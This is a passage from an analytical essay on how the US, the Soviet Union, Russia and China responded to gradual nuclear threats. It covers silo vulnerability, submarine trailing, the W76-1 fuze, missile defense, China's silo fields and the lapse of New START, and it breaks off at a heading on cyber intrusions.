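The alarm was premature, though it responded to a real trend. The Soviet Union did not deploy missiles with a CEP of about 220 meters until 1988, and Podvig calculates that in 1991 it barely had the capability that American intelligence had credited it with a decade earlier. The commission's forecast about silos has also held up reasonably well. It expected that even non-nuclear weapons might one day threaten fixed targets, and *Assessing the Lethality of Conventional Weapons against Strategic Missile Silos* (Snyder, 2024) now applies the same kind of calculation to those weapons. Threat inflation of this kind is probably common with gradual threats, because people who want a response have to describe a danger that is a decade away as if it were immediate.

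The Soviet Union had more reason than the United States to worry about its silos. In 1979 about 40 percent of them could withstand no more than 150 pounds of pressure per square inch, while American analysts estimated that Soviet silos could withstand at least 5,000. Podvig calculates that only about 300 of the 1,400 Soviet silo-based missiles would have survived an American attack, and that the number then fell steadily as American missiles improved. No shock forced Soviet leaders to respond, but they strengthened some silos, built warning radars and worked on mobile missiles. Development of a truck-mounted ICBM began in 1969. It proved unsatisfactory, and a better one, the Topol, entered service in 1985. The Soviet Union had 288 Topols by 1990. Podvig attributes much of the overall Soviet buildup to the momentum of the defense industry, so fear of American accuracy was not the only cause.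 Still, Soviet leaders, who did not have to persuade voters as American leaders did in Nevada, kept paying for mobile missiles through years of setbacks.

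## Hidden American gains in submarine tracking and warhead fuzing

American analysts misjudged the accuracy of Soviet missiles, but they could watch the test flights. Moscow had much less evidence of two American improvements. From the late 1960s the US Navy followed Soviet missile submarines through the open ocean, and in 2009 it began receiving its most common nuclear warhead with a new fuze. Neither improvement increased the number of American nuclear weapons, and no satellite could photograph either. They are probably the closest historical parallels to a counterforce buildup that consists of software.

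### Following the missile submarines

The Soviet Union's first large class of modern missile submarines, which NATO called the Yankee, went to sea in the late 1960s. Each carried 16 missiles with a range of only about 1,300 nautical miles, so the submarines had to cross most of an ocean to threaten American cities. *Open Source Document That Discusses Soviet Knowledge of SOSUS* (Rule, 2013) quotes a Russian reference work on the long transit times of Yankees and older submarines from their bases.

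The US Navy used that journey to find them. Radio direction finding and other intelligence revealed when a submarine left port, and SOSUS, a network of microphones on the seabed, picked up its noise at sea. An American attack submarine, the type that hunts other vessels, then tried to follow it during its patrol. According to the Submarine Force Museum's *Cold War Cat and Mouse Part III*, if war broke out, the American crew would try to sink the Soviet submarine as it launched its first missiles. Some planners wanted to attack earlier, when the crew heard the missile hatches open.

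The Navy guarded this work so closely that even its top-secret documents did not mention it until the late 1970s, according to the Submarine Force Museum's *Cold War Cat and Mouse Part I*. An American official who relied on those documents would have misjudged the nuclear balance as badly as a Soviet official.

Long and Green (2015), in *Stalking the Secure Second Strike*, argue that scholars have greatly underrated American efforts to track submarines and mobile missiles. Most scholars had assumed that an attacker could not reliably find either, which would make a secure second strike easy to obtain. Long and Green describe large American intelligence programs that tracked both with important success, during the Cold War and after it. They caution against reading stronger claims into their argument. Ross (2015), in *Article Review 41*, admired their research but expected critics to object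 to how often they write "surely", "likely" and "could have". Such hedging is hard to avoid when so many of the records are still secret.

Even excellent tracking would have left a risk that few presidents would accept. Suppose five Soviet submarines were at sea, and the Navy had a 90 percent chance of sinking each one before it fired. The chance of sinking all five would be 0.9⁵, or 59 percent, and a single survivor could launch 16 missiles. Tracking weakened the Soviet Union's second-strike capability but came nowhere near eliminating it, since the country also had more than a thousand missiles in silos.

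### The Walker ring and other causes

In late 1967 John Walker, a U.S. Navy communications specialist, began selling secrets to the Soviet Union. He later recruited a friend, his brother and his son. Until the FBI arrested Walker in May 1985, the ring supplied documents and cipher machine settings that let the Soviets read American naval messages. According to the Submarine Force Museum, the Soviets used Walker's material and other intelligence to restructure their plans for a naval war. American officials had expected to win such a war "easily, overwhelmingly", but secret sources gained in the late 1970s showed them that they would lose more submarines than they had thought, so they had to rewrite their own plan.

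Walker was only partly to blame for the loss of the American advantage, because tracking depended on several conditions. According to a popular history quoted in the blog post *Shadowing Soviet subs during the cold war*, Soviet submarines had to stay fairly noisy and keep patrolling in the open ocean, and their crews had to remain unaware of how often the Americans followed them.

The Soviet Union would have moved away from open-ocean patrols even without Walker's help. In 1972 it sent the first Delta submarine to sea, with a missile that could fly 4,210 nautical miles. A Delta could hit the United States from waters near the Soviet Union, where Soviet ships and aircraft could protect it. Soviet designers had begun work on the missile in the mid-1960s, before Walker made his first sale, and the Soviet navy had made protecting its missile submarines a priority as soon as the Yankees entered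 service. Yankees continued to cross the ocean into the 1980s, so the Americans lost this advantage gradually as Deltas joined the fleet.

Walker's effect on submarine noise is harder to judge. Soviet submarines became much quieter from the late 1970s, and his material probably showed the Soviet navy how easily the Americans could hear them. But a noisy submarine also has trouble hearing others, so Soviet engineers had reason to make theirs quieter regardless of Walker. In the early 1980s, a Toshiba subsidiary and a Norwegian company also illegally supplied them with advanced equipment for machining propellers. Walker's spying may have made quieting more urgent without being its main cause.

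Walker mattered mostly because he changed what Soviet commanders knew. They had learned about SOSUS, the American network of seabed microphones, from other sources, but Walker revealed that American submarines were following theirs from a few miles behind. Without him, the Soviet Union would probably still have moved most of its missile submarines out of easy reach, but it might have kept sending Yankee submarines across the Atlantic without realizing the danger.

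The Soviet Union responded without a focusing event. A spy gave private evidence to a small number of officials, who did not need to convince a parliament or voters. Even without knowing about the trailing, they had reason to build the most effective countermeasure, a longer-range missile, because they wanted to keep their submarines away from Western navies.

### A fuze that does the work of three warheads

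The W76-1 is a 100-kiloton warhead for the Trident II missile, which American and British submarines carry. The original W76 had a fuze that detonated it at a height fixed before launch, so a warhead flying slightly too far passed over its target and exploded beyond it. But a warhead can also destroy a silo by exploding within a certain space above it. The W76-1's fuze measures the warhead's altitude as it descends, calculates whether it will overshoot, and adjusts the height of the explosion so that more of the overshooting warheads explode inside that space.

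The fuze turns many near misses into hits without making the missile more accurate or the explosion more powerful. *How US nuclear force modernization is undermining strategic stability* (Kristensen, McKinzie and Postol, 2017) estimates how many. Hans Kristensen tracks nuclear arsenals at the Federation of American Scientists, and Theodore Postol is a physicist who once advised the Navy. The table shows the paper's estimates for silos of two strengths. The last column adds a calculation of how many of Russia's 136 silo-based missiles would survive an attack with two warheads per silo if every warhead worked.

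| Pressure the silo can withstand | Fuze | Chance that one warhead destroys it | Survivors of 136 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 pounds per square inch | Old | About 50% | 34 |
| 10,000 pounds per square inch | New | 86% | 3 |
| 2,000 pounds per square inch | Old | 83% | 4 |
| 2,000 pounds per square inch | New | 99% | 0 |

Kristensen and his co-authors wrote that the fuze roughly tripled the killing power of American ballistic missiles, meaning that one new warhead does about as much as three old ones. Three old warheads together would have an 87.5 percent chance of destroying the strongest silo. Each warhead's chance of destroying a silo rose by a factor of only about 1.7, rather than three.

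An attack on all 136 silos would take 272 warheads, just over half of the 506 W76-1s that the Navy had on its submarines. The Navy could then aim its 384 larger W88 warheads, which already had a similar fuze, at deeply buried command posts. By the same estimate, the share of warheads on American submarines that could destroy hardened targets rose from about 20 percent to 100 percent in the decade to 2017.

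Arms-control counts did not change, because New START, the American-Russian treaty that took effect in 2011, limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads regardless of how destructive each one was. On these figures, the Navy would have needed over 1,400 of the old warheads to threaten the strongest silos as effectively as its 506 new ones did. Russian inspectors would easily have noticed an increase that large, and it would have put the United States over the limit.

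### How strong the estimate is

The size of the gain depends heavily on how much pressure Russian silos can withstand. Kristensen and his co-authors note that the American military assumes 10,000 pounds per square inch or more for two important types, but they also give 2,000 as the actual figure for almost all hardened targets, including ICBMs. If the lower figure is right, two old warheads per silo would already have left only about four missiles intact, and the new fuze made little difference. American analysts greatly overestimated the strength of many Soviet silos in the 1970s, so the higher figure may also be too high.

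In 1997, however, Rear Admiral George Nanos, who ran the Navy's missile programs, wrote that the old warhead could threaten only urban and industrial targets because its fuze could not place the explosion at the right height. He wrote that with a new fuze, the warhead could meet the requirement for hard targets. Nanos was arguing for the program and had reason to exaggerate its benefits, but his account is hard to reconcile with an 83 percent chance of destroying a silo with the old fuze.

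The estimates also leave out warhead failures. If 15 percent of warheads fail independently, about 45 of the strongest silos would survive with the old fuze and 10 with the new one. The new fuze is still a large improvement, but the ten surviving missiles, with several warheads each, could destroy many cities.

Keir Lieber and Daryl Press, political scientists who have long studied counterforce, estimate a smaller gain. According to the Center for Public Integrity, they estimate that the fuzes roughly doubled the destructive power of the American submarine fleet. Even a doubling would be a large gain from a component about two feet high. Part of the difference between the estimates may come from the W88s, which had less room for improvement.

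Vladimir Dvorkin, a retired Russian general, rejected the whole argument in *U.S. Nuclear Warheads' Scary Modernization*, a collection of expert replies from the Russian International Affairs Council. He called the improvement relatively insignificant and said the United States would not use such a light warhead against silos, because the W88 was better suited to them. He may be right about American war plans, which are secret. But Nanos had said the new fuze was meant for hard targets, and Pentagon budget documents for fiscal 2016 said it added "an efficient hard target kill capability".

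### Twenty years in the open

Nanos published his remarks in the journal *Submarine Review*. The fuze became a formal project in 1998, full production began in September 2008, and the Navy received the first finished warhead in February 2009. By the end of 2016, the government had produced about 1,200 of these warheads.

Kristensen had already described the fuze's purpose in the Federation of American Scientists' *Small Fuze*, a post written before the first delivery, which he expected in September 2007. He was answering the British defense secretary, Des Browne, who had denied on BBC radio that the fuze would improve Britain's warheads. Kristensen wrote about it again in 2011, as did Postol in 2014. The 2017 article drew much more attention because it explained the mechanism and gave numbers, but readers of the *Submarine Review* could have known the main point twenty years earlier.

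American agencies described the fuze differently to different audiences. *Did a warhead's refurbishment enhance its military capabilities?* (Physics Today, 2017) contrasts the Pentagon's budget language with a fact sheet from the National Nuclear Security Administration, which builds the warheads. The agency maintained that the refurbished W76-1 "does not provide new military capabilities". The Obama administration had promised in 2010 not to provide any, so acknowledging that the fuze added new capabilities would have meant admitting to a broken promise.

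Because of the official description, the fuze caused little controversy in Congress. Kristensen and his co-authors suspect that even government policymakers missed its importance, since the change looked minor to anyone without technical training. The fuze was part of a program to keep old warheads working, and it advanced through routine steps such as a study, a budget line and a flight test. The information was public, but the threat escaped attention because it grew gradually, with no sudden event for newspapers to report.

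The fuzing technology was closer to computing than to explosives. Kristensen and his co-authors quote a description of the W88 fuze, which Lockheed developed in the 1980s, as "an early and sophisticated use of artificial intelligence in a weapon". By today's standards it was a simple program that made one decision, but it could make an existing warhead much more likely to destroy a silo.

### What Russia did about it

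Russia's government does not seem to have said anything publicly about the fuze. The 2017 article closes with remarks Vladimir Putin made in 2016 about missile defense. The council published replies from six Russians, all retired officers or independent experts, who disagreed with one another.

Viktor Yesin, a retired colonel general, said the information was "nothing new" to Russia's leaders, who had taken it into account in their defense plans. Alexey Arbatov, an arms control specialist, inferred that Moscow was not especially worried, because it was about to make its silos more valuable targets. Russia's new heavy missile, the Sarmat, would carry ten warheads and go into the same silos that had held the old one.

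Others saw a greater danger. Dmitry Stefanovich pointed out that if the United States needed fewer warheads for the silos, it could use the rest for a more complete surprise attack. He suggested that putting missiles on trains might be a better investment than defending the Sarmat's silos. Alexander Antonov wanted four missile submarines at sea at all times and a quarter of the truck-mounted missiles on patrol.

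None of this shows that the fuze changed Russian policy. Russia was already building mobile missiles and submarines, and Kristensen and his co-authors concede that its planners would have expected to lose the silos to American land-based missiles anyway. Yesin's claim is believable because the evidence had been public since 1997. If he is right, Russian officials noticed a small technical change that most American politicians overlooked, understandably, since it threatened Russia's own missiles.

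### When to reveal a secret capability

A hidden weapon cannot deter a rival who does not know about it. *Invisible Doomsday Machines* (Green and Long, 2017) illustrates this with the film *Dr. Strangelove*, in which the Soviet Union has built, but not yet announced, a machine that will destroy the world if anyone attacks. But if a state reveals a capability, the rival may find a way to defeat it.

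Green and Long argue in *Conceal or Reveal?* that, in a long peacetime competition, a government may gain more from revealing a capability to impress its rival now than from saving it for a war that may never come. Most earlier scholars thought that governments had little reason to reveal such capabilities. Green and Long expect a government to reveal a capability more readily when it could find another way to do the same job if the first were lost, and when the rival may not be able to counter it. A unique capability that the rival could easily defeat is best kept secret.

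In the 1970s the US Navy had no good substitute for trailing the Soviets' Yankee-class missile submarines, and the Soviets could have responded by escorting them or keeping them near home if they had found out. The Navy stayed silent about the trailing. In 1985 Navy Secretary John Lehman said publicly that American attack submarines would go after Soviet missile submarines in a war. Ford and Rosenberg (2005), in *The Naval Intelligence Underpinnings of Reagan's Maritime Strategy*, describe this as part of a wider plan to put pressure on the Kremlin in a crisis. By then the Soviets had already moved many of their submarines closer to home and made them quieter, so the Navy had less to lose by talking. Lehman also revealed only the Navy's intentions and kept its methods secret.

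Walker's arrest cannot explain the change, because the Navy had drawn up the strategy before it knew of his spying. Lehman's effort to get Congress to pay for a fleet of 600 ships probably contributed, since a bold plan for using them helped his case.

The theory explains the fuze less well. The United States had other warheads that could destroy silos, and Russia could not protect its silos quickly or cheaply. Both conditions favored an announcement, which might have strengthened deterrence, but the government denied that there was anything to announce. In his earlier post, Kristensen had asked the British government what use the new capability was if Britain could not tell its adversaries about it. The most likely explanation is that American officials were more concerned about Congress and their own promise than about Moscow. If Russian experts already understood the fuze, the denials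 also did little harm abroad.

A government can therefore keep quiet about an improvement even when it has little to fear from its rival's response. Domestic politics encouraged Lehman to speak and the nuclear agency to stay silent.

### Whether nuclear forces are becoming harder to protect

Lieber and Press see such improvements as part of a broader trend. In their 2006 article "The End of MAD?", they argued that the United States was close to being able to destroy Russia's long-range nuclear forces in a first strike. MAD stands for mutual assured destruction, in which both sides have a second-strike capability. Ludvik (2017), in *Article Review 88*, credits them with questioning entrenched beliefs.

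Lieber and Press (2017), in *The New Era of Counterforce*, extended the argument to other countries. In their view, greater accuracy has made strong shelters less protective, and better sensors and computers that can process their data have made hiding less effective. They conclude that the United States should improve its counterforce capabilities and avoid reducing its arsenal.

Jon Wolfsthal, who advised Joe Biden on nuclear weapons during the Obama administration, drew nearly the opposite lesson from better warheads. He told the Center for Public Integrity that they had helped persuade military leaders that the United States could safely deploy about a third fewer warheads. The disagreement is partly about what the weapons are for. Better warheads allow a smaller force if the goal is to cover a fixed list of targets, but a country that also wants to stay ahead in a race to find and destroy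 an opponent's weapons may never have enough of them.

Snyder, Pelopidas and colleagues replied to Lieber and Press in the same journal with *New Era or New Error?* (2019). Another Russian expert, Alexander Yermakov, made a more specific objection to the alarm over the fuze, arguing that Russia would still have submarines and truck-mounted missiles if it lost every silo. Kristensen and his co-authors had suggested that American warheads could set fire to the forests where the trucks hide, but Yermakov pointed out that the crews need only minutes to launch and would have no reason to wait for the fire.

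The evidence for fixed silos is therefore much stronger than the evidence for mobile forces. *The Standstill Conundrum*, an essay that largely accepts Lieber and Press's argument, expects the United States, Russia and China to lose their secure second strikes at about the same time, but only in 20 or 25 years. It cites a review of expert opinion that found a counter-prediction for every prediction about these technologies. New sensors can help an attacker find missiles, but better decoys and communications can help a defender protect them.

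The history of submarine tracking is also evidence that safety doesn't decline steadily. Soviet missile submarines were harder to threaten in 1985 than in 1970, even though American sensors had improved. But the recovery took well over a decade, and the Soviet Union had other missiles to rely on during that time. A country with a small nuclear force and no spy in its rival's navy could be in danger for just as long without knowing it.

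## American missile defense and the Russian and Chinese replies

For more than twenty years, Russia has been building weapons to get past an American missile defense that could not stop a large Russian attack. China has improved its missiles partly to get past the same defense, and since 2020 it has dug more than 300 new silos. Both countries responded to the American defense even though it grew slowly and harmed nobody, so states do not always ignore gradual threats.

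### Forty-four interceptors

The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 barred the United States and the Soviet Union from defending their whole territory against missiles. The reasoning was that neither side would gain from striking first if it could not stop the retaliation. From 1974 each could protect one site with up to 100 interceptors. In December 2001 President George W. Bush announced that the United States would leave the treaty, mainly so that it could defend itself against a few missiles from a country such as North Korea, and the withdrawal took effect in June 2002.

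The American military put its first interceptors into silos in 2004. It now has 44 in Alaska and California, and an attack of even moderate size would overwhelm them, according to the Atlantic Council's *Golden Dome needs a price tag and a clear objective to succeed*. Interceptors have hit their targets in little more than half of tests since 1999, under controlled conditions. If half of the 44 worked in a war, they would stop 22 of the more than a thousand warheads on Russia's long-range missiles.

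The Arms Control Association's *New Russian Weapons Raise Arms Race Fears* describes Russian officials' concern that American nuclear forces, conventional weapons and missile defenses could together threaten Russia's second-strike capability. Suppose an American first strike left Russia with ten missiles carrying four warheads each. American interceptors might stop 22 of the 40 warheads, if decoys did not fool them. The other 18 would get through, so even in this case the present system is too small to protect the United States, but one several times larger might come close.

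The 44 interceptors are fewer than the 100 that the treaty allowed, though it would have banned these because they defend the whole country. Russia was therefore preparing mainly for what the United States might build next. A new missile can take more than ten years to develop and stay in service for thirty, so its designers have to guess what defenses it will face decades later instead of waiting until the threat is obvious.

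### The weapons Putin unveiled in 2018

On March 1, 2018, Vladimir Putin presented new weapons, with videos, in his annual address to parliament. According to TASS's *Russia makes rapid headway in making new strategic weapons*, he asked about American missile defense, "What have we done apart from protests and warnings?" He said that Russia had been working on its answer since the United States left the treaty. Cooper's *Russia's Invincible Weapons* lists six systems from the speech. The table shows how each might help Russia against American defenses, and its status in late 2026.

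| Weapon | How it would help | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Avangard, a glider that a long-range missile releases | Turns in flight, so its path is hard to predict | On duty since 2019 |
| Kinzhal, a missile that aircraft launch | Flies fast and maneuvers, but only at regional range | On duty since 2017 and used against Ukraine with conventional warheads |
| Sarmat, a heavy ICBM | Carries many warheads and could approach over the South Pole | Russia appears to be preparing to deploy it |
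| Burevestnik, a nuclear-powered cruise missile | Could fly low and take a very long route around defenses | In development |
| Poseidon, a nuclear-powered underwater drone | Avoids missile defenses altogether | In development |
| A laser | Protects mobile missiles from satellites, by official accounts | On trial duty since 2018 |

The dates for Avangard and Kinzhal come from Putin's own remarks in May 2026, reported in TVC's *Путин сообщил о завершающей стадии работ над "Буревестником" и "Посейдоном"* (2026). He also said that work on Burevestnik and Poseidon was in its final stage. Russia had announced successful tests of both in October 2025.

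Sarmat has had the most trouble. Putin promised in 2021 that the first regiment would be on duty at the end of 2022, then repeatedly postponed it. Sega's *Путин пак започна да дрънка “нови, невиждани оръжия* (2026) cites a count of at least ten such promises since 2021. One missile exploded during a test in September 2024. After a test in May 2026 that Russia called successful, Putin promised deployment by the end of the year. Murdoch's *Russia moves troubled Sarmat nuclear missile toward deployment despite repeated test failures* (2026) reports that analysts at the International Institute for Strategic Studies saw signs of preparation in satellite images that November but still doubted the missile's reliability.

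### Whether the treaty exit was the event

The American exit from the treaty could have been the shock that got Russia to respond. It was a single, widely known event, and Russian officials have complained about it ever since. According to RFE/RL, Putin claimed in the 2018 speech that the exit had forced Russia to upgrade its arsenal and that he had warned the West of this in 2004.

But it was a poor focusing event because it came with warning. Bush had campaigned on missile defense in 2000, American officials told Putin of the decision in advance, and the treaty itself required six months' notice. Putin's first response was mild. He called the decision a mistake but said it did not threaten Russia's security, and in May 2002 he signed a new treaty with Bush to reduce deployed warheads. The day after the American exit took effect, Russia announced that it no longer considered itself bound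 by START II, an agreement that would have banned land-based missiles with several warheads. This was useful to Russia because such missiles are good at overwhelming defenses, and it required almost no sacrifice.

Some of the work had also begun much earlier. Soviet designers started developing a gliding warhead in the 1980s in response to President Reagan's missile defense plans, and Russia reportedly tested one again in the summer of 2001, before Bush's announcement. Sarmat replaces an aging Soviet missile that Russia would have had to retire anyway.

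The US withdrawal from the ABM Treaty still mattered because it removed the legal limit on American missile defenses. It also gave Russian officials who wanted new weapons a stronger argument than any single interceptor would have, and they could use it for the next twenty years.

Other explanations for the 2018 speech have little to do with American defenses. Putin faced an election on March 18. Coalson and Schreck (2018), in *Putin's 'State Of The Nation' Speech*, noticed that, unlike the year before, he addressed the citizens of Russia before the members of parliament. An analyst at Brookings thought Putin was exaggerating the American threat because he had little to offer ordinary Russians. Jamestown Foundation's *Putin Unveils Array of Nuclear ‘Super Weapons’ Aimed at US* (2018) describes a campaign built on Russia's status as a nuclear superpower.

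The election explains why Putin gave the speech when he did, but not why engineers had spent many years on the weapons. Arms Control Wonk's *Putin's wonder weapons* lists a November 2015 article on the underwater drone, more than two years before the speech. Prestige and the interests of the defense industry better explain the programs themselves. If Russia had only wanted to defeat 44 interceptors, it could have added decoys and a few dozen warheads to missiles it already had. A nuclear-powered cruise missile is a very expensive way to do that, and makes more sense as insurance against a far larger defense or as a project a design bureau wanted to build.

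Russia probably looked for ways around American missile defense because of the threat it posed, but chose so many exotic ones because of industry and prestige. Russia therefore responded to a gradual threat, but one that was unusually easy to follow, because the American program had a public budget and announced tests, and Russia knew where the interceptors were.

### China and the Belgrade bombing

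On May 7, 1999, during NATO's air war over Kosovo, an American plane bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three Chinese citizens. The United States said it had meant to hit a Yugoslav military agency and had the wrong address, but many Chinese officials did not believe this. The bombing fits Birkland's definition of a focusing event much better than the treaty exit does.

In *Under the Nuclear Shadow* (2025), the political scientist Fiona Cunningham argues that the bombing helped convince Chinese leaders that they had too few ways to put pressure on the United States, since a threat to start a nuclear war over such an incident would not have been believable. They put more money into accurate conventional missiles, cyberattack units and anti-satellite weapons, one of which China tested on an old weather satellite in 2007. China had been working on several of these since the Gulf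 War and the Taiwan crisis of 1995–96, so the bombing sped up a shift already under way.

China's nuclear stockpile changed little in size for two decades. The Federation of American Scientists once estimated it at about 200 warheads, and in 2020 the Pentagon still put it in the low 200s. China had more reason than Russia to fear missile defense, because around 2000 it had only about 20 missiles that could reach most of the United States. If the United States fired two interceptors at each of 20 warheads, and half the interceptors worked, only five warheads would get through, even if the United States had not struck first. China responded mainly with better weapons, including truck-mounted missiles, submarines and several warheads on some of its older missiles.

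The large increase in China's arsenal came later. *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) estimates that China has about 620 warheads, with more in production. The Pentagon's estimate rose from the low 200s in 2020 to more than 400 in 2022 and more than 600 in 2024. Part of that rise may be a correction, since Kristensen and Korda had estimated about 320 warheads in 2020. The Pentagon still expects more than 1,000 by 2030, but it has dropped an earlier projection of about 1,500 by 2035.

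Even the current number of Chinese warheads is uncertain. Kristensen and colleagues reach their estimate of 600 only by assigning up to 160 warheads to China's new silos. The Pentagon thinks China has loaded more than 100 of these silos, but the researchers have not seen widespread loading in commercial satellite images. China keeps nearly all its warheads in storage, away from the missiles.

Some analysts think the official estimates are too low. Schneider (2026), in *The 2025 Pentagon Assessment of Chinese Nuclear Weapons Capabilities*, quotes General Anthony Cotton, then head of American nuclear forces, as saying in 2025 that China had "outpaced every previous estimate that we've made." His statement is true only of recent estimates. In 1984 the Defense Intelligence Agency projected more than 800 Chinese warheads by 1994, and in 1999 it projected more than 460 by 2020, over twice the number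 the Pentagon reported in 2020. American analysts have both overestimated and underestimated Chinese forces by wide margins, as they did with Soviet missiles.

### Why China built the silos

China began building three silo fields in its northern deserts in March 2020, with 120, 110 and 90 silos. Kristensen and colleagues note that the fields lie deeper inside China than nearly all its other ICBM bases and out of range of American conventional cruise missiles. The silos are about three kilometers apart, so one warhead could not destroy two. An attacker who aimed two warheads at each of the 320 silos would need 640, about 40 percent of the warheads New START then allowed the United States to deploy. China could make the attacker use that many even if most silos were empty, much as Carter planned to do with the MX shelters.

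These features suggest that China wanted to protect its ability to retaliate. But Tong Zhao, an expert on Chinese nuclear policy, thinks the leadership had a broader political motive. According to Semafor's summary of his argument, Chinese leaders believed their apparent weakness was encouraging the United States to be more assertive, and they wanted to make it less confident in its dominance. Some American officials say China wants to match the American arsenal. Kristensen and colleagues find no evidence for this, and point out that even 1,500 warheads would be less than half the current American stockpile.

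Fear of a first strike explains the design of the silo fields well but their timing less well, because American accuracy and missile defense had been improving for decades. Zhao's account fits the timing better, since relations with the United States had become much worse by 2020. Xi Jinping, who took power in 2012, may also have reassessed the danger. Kristensen and colleagues argue that American forces could never have destroyed all the missiles that China hides in mountain tunnels, but Chinese leaders may not have wanted to rely on that.

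China's nuclear arsenal changed little for decades and then grew rapidly, which looks like the delayed jump that institutional friction produces. If so, no single event was necessary to trigger the increase. The Chinese government has barely acknowledged that the silo fields exist, so nobody outside it can tell when its leaders decided to expand the arsenal or what persuaded them.

### The discoveries of 2021

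Independent researchers found the silos in commercial satellite images and made them public. Jeffrey Lewis and Decker Eveleth of the Middlebury Institute announced the first field at the end of June 2021. Korda and Kristensen described the second in July, and Roderick Lee, a researcher at an Air Force institute, described the third in August.

American officials already knew about China's buildup. That spring, Admiral Charles Richard, who led American nuclear forces as head of Strategic Command, had told Congress that China was adding silo-based missiles, potentially on a large scale. After the second discovery, Strategic Command posted on Twitter that "the public has discovered what we have been saying all along." The researchers mainly gave Congress and journalists pictures of what officials had described in general terms.

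On October 16, 2021, the *Financial Times* reported that a Chinese rocket had carried a glider around the world that summer in a weapons test, and that the glider had then flown back to China and missed its target by about two dozen miles. A weapon like this could approach the United States from the south, while most American missile defenses face north. China said it had tested a reusable spacecraft. General Mark Milley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said on October 27 that he did not know if the test was "quite a Sputnik moment", but that it was very close to one.

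Americans heard about Sputnik within hours, but China kept its test secret, and American officials knew about it for more than two months before the newspaper did. The idea behind the Chinese test was also old, since the Soviet Union had deployed a weapon in the late 1960s that could attack from orbit. Milley's remark led to nothing like the new agencies and education law of 1958.

### What changed in Washington

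Congress added about $25 billion to Biden's 2022 defense request, but the Senate Armed Services Committee had approved the increase in July 2021 and the House committee at the start of September, both before the public learned of the orbital test. The first silo discoveries may have helped, though many members had wanted a larger budget since Biden proposed his that spring.

In December Congress created the Strategic Posture Commission, with six Republican and six Democratic appointees, to review American nuclear strategy. The commission reported in October 2023 that the United States would soon face two nuclear rivals of comparable strength for the first time. Its members agreed unanimously that the existing plans for new weapons were necessary but insufficient. They wanted the government to prepare to put more warheads on its missiles, consider making some new ICBMs mobile, and build defenses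 against limited Russian or Chinese attacks meant to intimidate the United States. Congress had set up a similar commission in 2008 without any shock, but China's buildup clearly shaped this one's conclusions.

In March 2024, Biden approved new guidance for planning nuclear war that required planners to prepare to deter Russia, China and North Korea at the same time. Presidents revise this guidance routinely, and the White House denied that this revision was a response to any single country. The table separates what officials had planned before the 2021 discoveries from what came afterward.

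| Measure | Before the discoveries | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| New ICBM, missile submarine and bomber | Begun under Obama to replace old weapons | Continued, despite a large cost overrun on the ICBM |
| Nuclear cruise missile for submarines | Proposed by the Trump administration in 2018 | Congress saved it after Biden tried to cancel it |
| Satellites to track gliding weapons | Contracts in 2020 | Continued with more urgency |
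| Strategic Posture Commission | One earlier commission, in 2008–09 | Created in December 2021 |
| Nuclear war guidance | Revised regularly | More attention to China from 2024 |

The commission's recommendations and the change in the guidance are the clearest effects of the Chinese buildup. They do not prove that the public discoveries mattered, because officials had their own satellites and would have seen the silos anyway. The expensive programs were already under way. The discoveries made those programs easier to justify, especially when costs rose, but no new weapon can be traced to the discoveries alone.

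### Golden Dome

Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025 and ordered a missile defense for the whole country a week later. Earlier presidents had intended such defenses for small attackers and relied on the threat of retaliation to deter Russia and China. Trump wanted to stop missiles from all of them. During his campaign he had promised a shield like Israel's Iron Dome, and Republicans had supported something similar since Reagan. The change of president mattered more to this shift in policy than any new event did, as with the defense budgets that Sharp studied.

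The Congressional Budget Office estimated that a system meeting Trump's order would cost $1.2 trillion over 20 years, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *CBO Estimates Golden Dome at $1.2 Trillion, Space-Based Interceptors Biggest Cost* (2026). Most of the money would go to interceptors in orbit, which have to hit a missile in the first three to five minutes of its flight. Because the interceptors keep moving, few are in position at any moment, and the office calculated that the United States would need 7,800 of them, at a cost of about $720 billion, to attack ten ICBMs launched at nearly the same time. That is $72 billion per missile, so an opponent could add missiles far more cheaply than the United States could add interceptors.

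The Pentagon's own plan is smaller, with an estimated cost of $185 billion. By 2028, the Pentagon intends to connect mostly existing systems to defend against attacks by small states and surprise attacks on American leaders. A second stage with newer technology should follow by 2035. The Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026) reports that twelve contractors have passed the first tests for space-based interceptors, with flight tests due in 2027.

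Congress has been more cautious about paying for it. For fiscal 2027 the administration asked for about $17.5 billion, nearly all of it through a special budget bill that needs only a simple majority in the Senate. The Senate's Republican leader doubted that such a bill would pass. MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding* describes a committee draft that would provide $9.4 billion through the regular budget instead.

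Russia and China objected without waiting for any of this hardware to be built. In May 2025, less than four months after Trump's order, they issued a joint statement that called the project deeply destabilizing. American supporters of Golden Dome cite the new Russian and Chinese missiles as a reason to build it. Russia had justified several of those missiles as a response to American defenses, so each side now treats the other's response as a new threat. This cycle can continue for decades without a single shock, because each new program gives the other side a justification for its next one.

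### After New START

New START expired on February 5, 2026, ending the limit of 1,550 deployed warheads on each side. The date had been known for five years. The Los Angeles Times' *A half-century of U.S.-Russian arms control ends* (2026) reported that Putin had offered to keep to the limits for another year if the United States did the same, but that Trump had not committed to this. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said that real arms control had to include China because of its "vast and rapidly growing stockpile."

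China's buildup therefore gave the administration a reason to let the treaty lapse. But Trump had already demanded in 2020 that China join the talks, before anyone had published a picture of the silo fields. The treaty was also much weaker by the time it lapsed, because inspections had stopped in 2020 due to COVID-19 and Russia had suspended its participation in 2023, during its war in Ukraine.

*(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentioned a reported informal agreement that neither side would do anything drastic for six months. When the six months ended in August, Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) reported that the two governments were not holding talks on the subject.

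In Shenzhen on November 19, Trump, Putin and Xi held the first talks between leaders on nuclear arms control since the treaty expired. Kang reports in *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit* that they agreed to discuss reducing nuclear risks but announced no limits. China still wants the United States and Russia to cut their much larger arsenals before it accepts any limits.

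## Cyber intrusions and AI incidents

Commercial satellites could photograph China's new missile silos but not a break-in to a computer network. Governments have faced software threats since the 1990s, first from human hackers and lately from AI models that can find and exploit software flaws themselves. How governments have responded to these threats is a useful guide to how they would treat a counterforce buildup consisting mostly of code.

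### The predicted "cyber Pearl Harbor"

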